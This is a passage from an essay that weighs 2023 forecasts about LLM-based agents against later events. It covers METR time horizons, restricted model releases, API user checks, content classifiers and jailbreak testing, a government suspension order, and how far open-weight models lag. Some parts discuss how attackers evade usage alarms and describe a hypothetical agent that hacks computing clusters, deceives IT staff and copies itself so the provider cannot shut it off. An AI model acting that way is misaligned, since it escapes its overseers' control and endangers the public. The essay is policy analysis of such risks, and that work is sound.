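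That makes credit harder to assign. A good wrapper can produce training examples that give the model itself the ability, and the wrapper may then no longer be necessary. Herd's supporters could fairly claim part of the success even where the final program is very simple.

Around the end of 2024, a commenter on the thread reassessed the original predictions. Progress had been somewhat slower than the commenter expected, because models needed special training, as in OpenAI's o1, before they became good at reasoning step by step, and because agents had trouble reading web pages until models could process images. The fix for both problems was mostly a change to the model. By then, Herd's forecast of an internet full of agents within a year had not come true, at least in any obvious form.

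The evaluator METR has the best-known measure of progress since then. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) reported that its original data had shown this horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The horizon grows about 3.3 times a year at the earlier rate and about ten times a year at the later one.

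These numbers settle part of the 2023 dispute. The skeptic was right that AutoGPT would not turn GPT-4 into a very powerful agent, but wrong to treat its failure as strong evidence against the approach. Today's agents still run a language model in a loop with tools and some form of memory, and they can do far more than AutoGPT could. Herd and Hayum judged the direction better than the skeptic did, and the EA Forum reader who thought the real danger lay in the next models came closest to being right.

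METR's trend can't show how much of the gain came from training, because it measures a model and its wrapper together. A fair test would put old models in new wrappers and new models in old ones. Still, several pieces of evidence suggest that training was the larger cause. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January results, linked the faster pace to rising spending on reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* article, also credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

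Time horizons are easy to misread, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than two-minute ones. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Estimates for long tasks are also uncertain. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that abilities relevant to AI research and development were also becoming harder to measure.

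Ordinary work may be harder still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths implied by METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the implied lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real projects are messier than test tasks, but with a gap this large, a week-long time horizon does not mean that a model can dependably replace a week of someone's work.

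Models are also weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reports, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This only partly eases Hayum's concern. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with a clear, checkable goal, such as a hacking exercise, but deciding whether a stranger's project is a fair target takes judgment. An agent that is much better at hacking than at choosing fair targets could be dangerous well before it can do a person's whole job.

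## What did Hayum propose, and how have his proposals and his forecast about open models held up?

Hayum closed his post with six ways to reduce the risk. He wasn't deeply attached to any of them and wanted to list everything he could think of. He called withholding the strongest models harsh but "a good starting point for proposals", and he wanted companies to consider stricter checks on API users right away. His last proposal was government oversight, which he hoped wouldn't be needed.

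Hayum preferred checking users to watching for dangerous agents. Checking people before giving them access can prevent a dangerous agent, while a company that looks for agents already running may find them too late.

### Withholding the strongest models

Hayum suggested that companies keep their most powerful models off the API so that outsiders couldn't build agents on them. He expected this to work for only a year or so, until someone released an open-weight model as good as GPT-4. He thought the delay would still help, because agents built on GPT-4 would be weaker than agents built on GPT-5 or GPT-6, and people concerned about safety would probably hold the stronger models. He said that in OpenAI's place, he would probably not release GPT-5 to the public. He hoped this would lead everyone, including China, to slow down.

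OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and stronger models after it. Anthropic came closer to Hayum's proposal with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company announced the model on April 7, 2026, but limited access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It gave about 150 more organizations access in early June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

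Hayum wanted to keep people from building agents, while Anthropic wanted to keep them from using Mythos Preview to break into computers. Anthropic itself ran it as an agent, and the model found thousands of serious security flaws, most of them without human steering. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

The restriction was also temporary. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic gave the general public access to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters against dangerous uses. Those nine weeks still gave defenders the kind of lead Hayum had hoped for. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, though each one stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

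### Checking users and their code

Hayum's most detailed proposals were for controls on API customers. OpenAI might run a background check on each customer, covering identity and "relevant attitudes and beliefs" about AI. Customers might also have to submit all the code they planned to use with GPT-4, so that OpenAI's models could scan it for agents likely to seek power. Hayum expected people to hide the suspicious parts. He thought the only workable answer might be to replace the API key, which left people free to do as they liked, with a new software system that contained the whole interface with GPT-4. He predicted an outcry from open-source developers but thought demand was high enough for people to accept the rules.

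Code scanning would reveal little about what an agent will do, a problem Hayum didn't mention. A picnic planner and ChaosGPT can run on the same program, because the user supplies the goal separately. A scan could show that someone had built an agent, but not that it was dangerous. Asking applicants about their beliefs would help even less if they lied.

Hayum wanted a check before anyone could use the API. Anthropic now checks some customers for a narrower purpose. In October 2026 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. Those who qualify get models with looser filters on hacking, while customers who never apply can still use the filtered models.

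Anthropic knew little about its other users. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to evaluate whether they needed controls to check the nationality of AI users.

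### Watching for runaway loops

Hayum thought call volume should be "a clear marker" of an agent, because a program that calls GPT-4 in a loop makes far more API calls than a person typing. Someone could spread the calls over several API keys, so he wanted companies to limit each person to one. He also suggested searching forums, GitHub and Twitter, where hobbyists liked to show off their agents, and training AI systems to recognize programs likely to become agents. The company could ban an agent's user if the stakes were low, but it might already be too late if they were high.

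Call volume was a rough signal even in 2023, since a shop whose chatbot served thousands of customers would also make many calls. It is nearly useless now that companies sell agents as ordinary products. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it advertised how long the model could work alone. In an early test at the payments company Stripe, the model made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Mythos 5 spent over a week on genomics research with little human input.

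Suppose 100,000 accounts run agents around the clock and ten of them belong to attackers. An alarm for heavy use would flag all 100,000, so only one flagged account in 10,000 would be an attacker's. The attackers could also slow down to avoid the alarm.

Companies therefore have to monitor what the agents do. Fable 5 comes with classifiers that check for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests.

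Checking content produces false alarms too. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If one session in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifiers caught every one, then at a 5% rate only one in every 500 flagged sessions would be dangerous. Banning every flagged user would be unreasonable at that ratio. Anthropic instead passes flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

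### Training models to refuse

Hayum also wanted companies to train their models to recognize attempts to use them to build a self-improving agent. The model would then refuse, and might flag or ban the account. He thought this should not be very difficult, given how well reinforcement learning from human feedback had worked. In that method, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people rate highly. But the raters would need to know AI and programming well to tell whether code was dangerous, and hiring them might be very expensive. He also expected open-weight models without such safeguards to arrive soon.

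Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, but Fable 5's classifiers do not cover building agents. Even in 2023, a model that refused to write an agent would have stopped very few people, because anyone could already download AutoGPT.

A commenter on Hayum's LessWrong post came closer to later practice by suggesting that a smaller model focused on reducing risks act as an "aligner" on top of the large one. Fable 5's classifiers, which are separate AI systems, do a similar job. Before Fable 5's release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unblocks a whole class of harmful behavior. They found none, though UK AISI made progress toward one in a short test.

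Amazon researchers later found a narrower way past the filters. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

### Public discussion and government oversight

Hayum wanted to explain the risks clearly and persuade people that building dangerous agents was wrong, but he expected little from this because public opinion is hard to change, and he did not want to depend on voluntary caution. His doubts were justified, since agents have become an ordinary product even though Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with a detailed account of its dangers.

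Hayum's last resort was government oversight. He thought a massive oversight program would be unpopular and would lead to a world that many people, including him, would rather avoid.

The US order of June 12 was abrupt, but much narrower than what Hayum had in mind. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)* (2026) called it unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department's letter. The government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' findings. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that one narrow jailbreak should not be enough reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and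 Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its strongest models so they could test the models and safeguards before release.

The European Union already has oversight based on legislation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can evaluate a model, restrict its availability in the EU and fine the company that supplies it. This is closer to the standing oversight Hayum described, but the rules apply to suppliers of models, not to hobbyists who write wrappers around them.

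### The stop button

In 2023, a LessWrong commenter argued that agents dependent on an API had the advantage that the provider could cut them off. The commenter made this argument under a post about AutoGPT and again under Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. The commenter imagined a later AutoGPT that hacked into a supercomputer cluster or tricked IT workers while pursuing some other goal. OpenAI could stop it by banning it from the API. The agent might get more API keys and start more copies of itself, but every copy would need OpenAI's model to make decisions, so the agent would have to break into OpenAI to escape for good. An agent running on an open-weight model would have no such "stop button", and the commenter feared that it could keep making copies unnoticed until it was too late.

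Another reader asked whether anybody could even identify AutoGPT as the program behind an incident. This is a serious difficulty, because OpenAI must trace an attack to one customer's API calls before it can close the right account. Cutting off access also leaves the wrapper intact, so an operator who loses one company's model can connect the same program to another company's.

The June order was in effect a large test of the switch, and Anthropic cut off two models worldwide the day it arrived. But Anthropic also examined the hacking tasks in the Amazon report and found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration exploit for one of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that its own model was not uniquely dangerous. Still, no government could have recalled every copy of Kimi K2.7 in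 the same way.

Open-weight agents are still partly subject to outside control because the largest models need expensive hardware. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Many users will have to rent machines, and a hosting company can shut down a customer that it knows is running a harmful agent. People who own enough hardware have no host that can shut them down. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) showed in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that a self-spreading program can run on open-weight models, beyond the reach of AI companies' controls.

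### Open models near GPT-4's level

Hayum correctly predicted that open models would come near GPT-4's level within one to two years, between April 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In April 2024, Meta reported 82.0% for its open-weight Llama 3 70B, though it is debatable whether that counts as near. Llama 3.1 405B clearly does, with a reported score of 87.3% that July, about 15 months after Hayum's post.

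By then the leading companies had moved on to newer models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before the release of an open model's weights a publicly available proprietary model first matched the open model's score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind by this measure. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind, counting from the first public version of OpenAI's o1.

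Estimates of the gap in 2026 depend on what researchers measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on overall ability and, in *Open-weight models*, on hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports UK AISI's own estimate for hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, a somewhat older comparison, uses 17 sets of tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

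| Estimate | Ability | How far open models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | 93 days for the best open model; 177 for the best American one |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, August 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, private tests | 8–10 months |

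The larger gap on private tests suggests that public tests make open models look better than they are, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on Raschka's index, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, only because 29 days had passed. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

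A three-month gap between open and proprietary models is large at the current pace. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every 3.6 months, and open models trail by the same three months on long tasks as in overall scores, the best open model can handle tasks a little more than half as long as the best proprietary one can.

Hayum's forecast about open models held up better than his idea of what would follow. He thought that once GPT-4-level models were open, agents pursuing instrumental goals might turn up everywhere. But GPT-4 itself made a poor agent, so an open model of the same quality was of little use for building agents. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used even DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.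 By that account, open models were not good enough for the agents Hayum had in mind until about the summer of 2026, two years after they reached GPT-4's level.

### What API controls can do once open models are good enough

Hayum had accepted that withholding a model would only delay others from matching it, and the lag of open models gives a rough idea of how long. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher overall than Fable 5 less than five months after Fable 5's release. In hacking, if open models lag by six to seven months, counting from April, they would reach Mythos Preview's level in October or November 2026, unless its jump in ability was unusually hard to match.

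How much a delay of a few months helps depends on the danger. Defenders can use the time to find and fix security flaws before attackers with open models exploit them. A delay helps less with an agent that misjudges what it is allowed to do, because users can't install a fix for somebody else's agent. In that case, it helps only if developers use the time to make the models themselves behave better.

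Companies may also be able to lengthen the delay. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, and Fable 5's classifiers redirect requests that seem to be part of such attempts to Opus 4.8. Blocking distillation would lengthen the delay if open developers rely heavily on other companies' outputs, but it is unclear how much they do.

Restrictions on an API probably work better against carelessness than against misuse. If Fable 5 keeps blocking an attacker's requests, the attacker has a good reason to download an open model and remove its guardrails. A careless hobbyist has no such reason and will tend to use whatever is convenient. As long as that is a filtered API, the hobbyist gets its protection without having to think about safety. This is useful because Hayum worried most about careless builders. They will lose that protection if they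 switch to open models for reasons such as price, and the models that Cloutier and colleagues describe are now good enough for many of them to switch.
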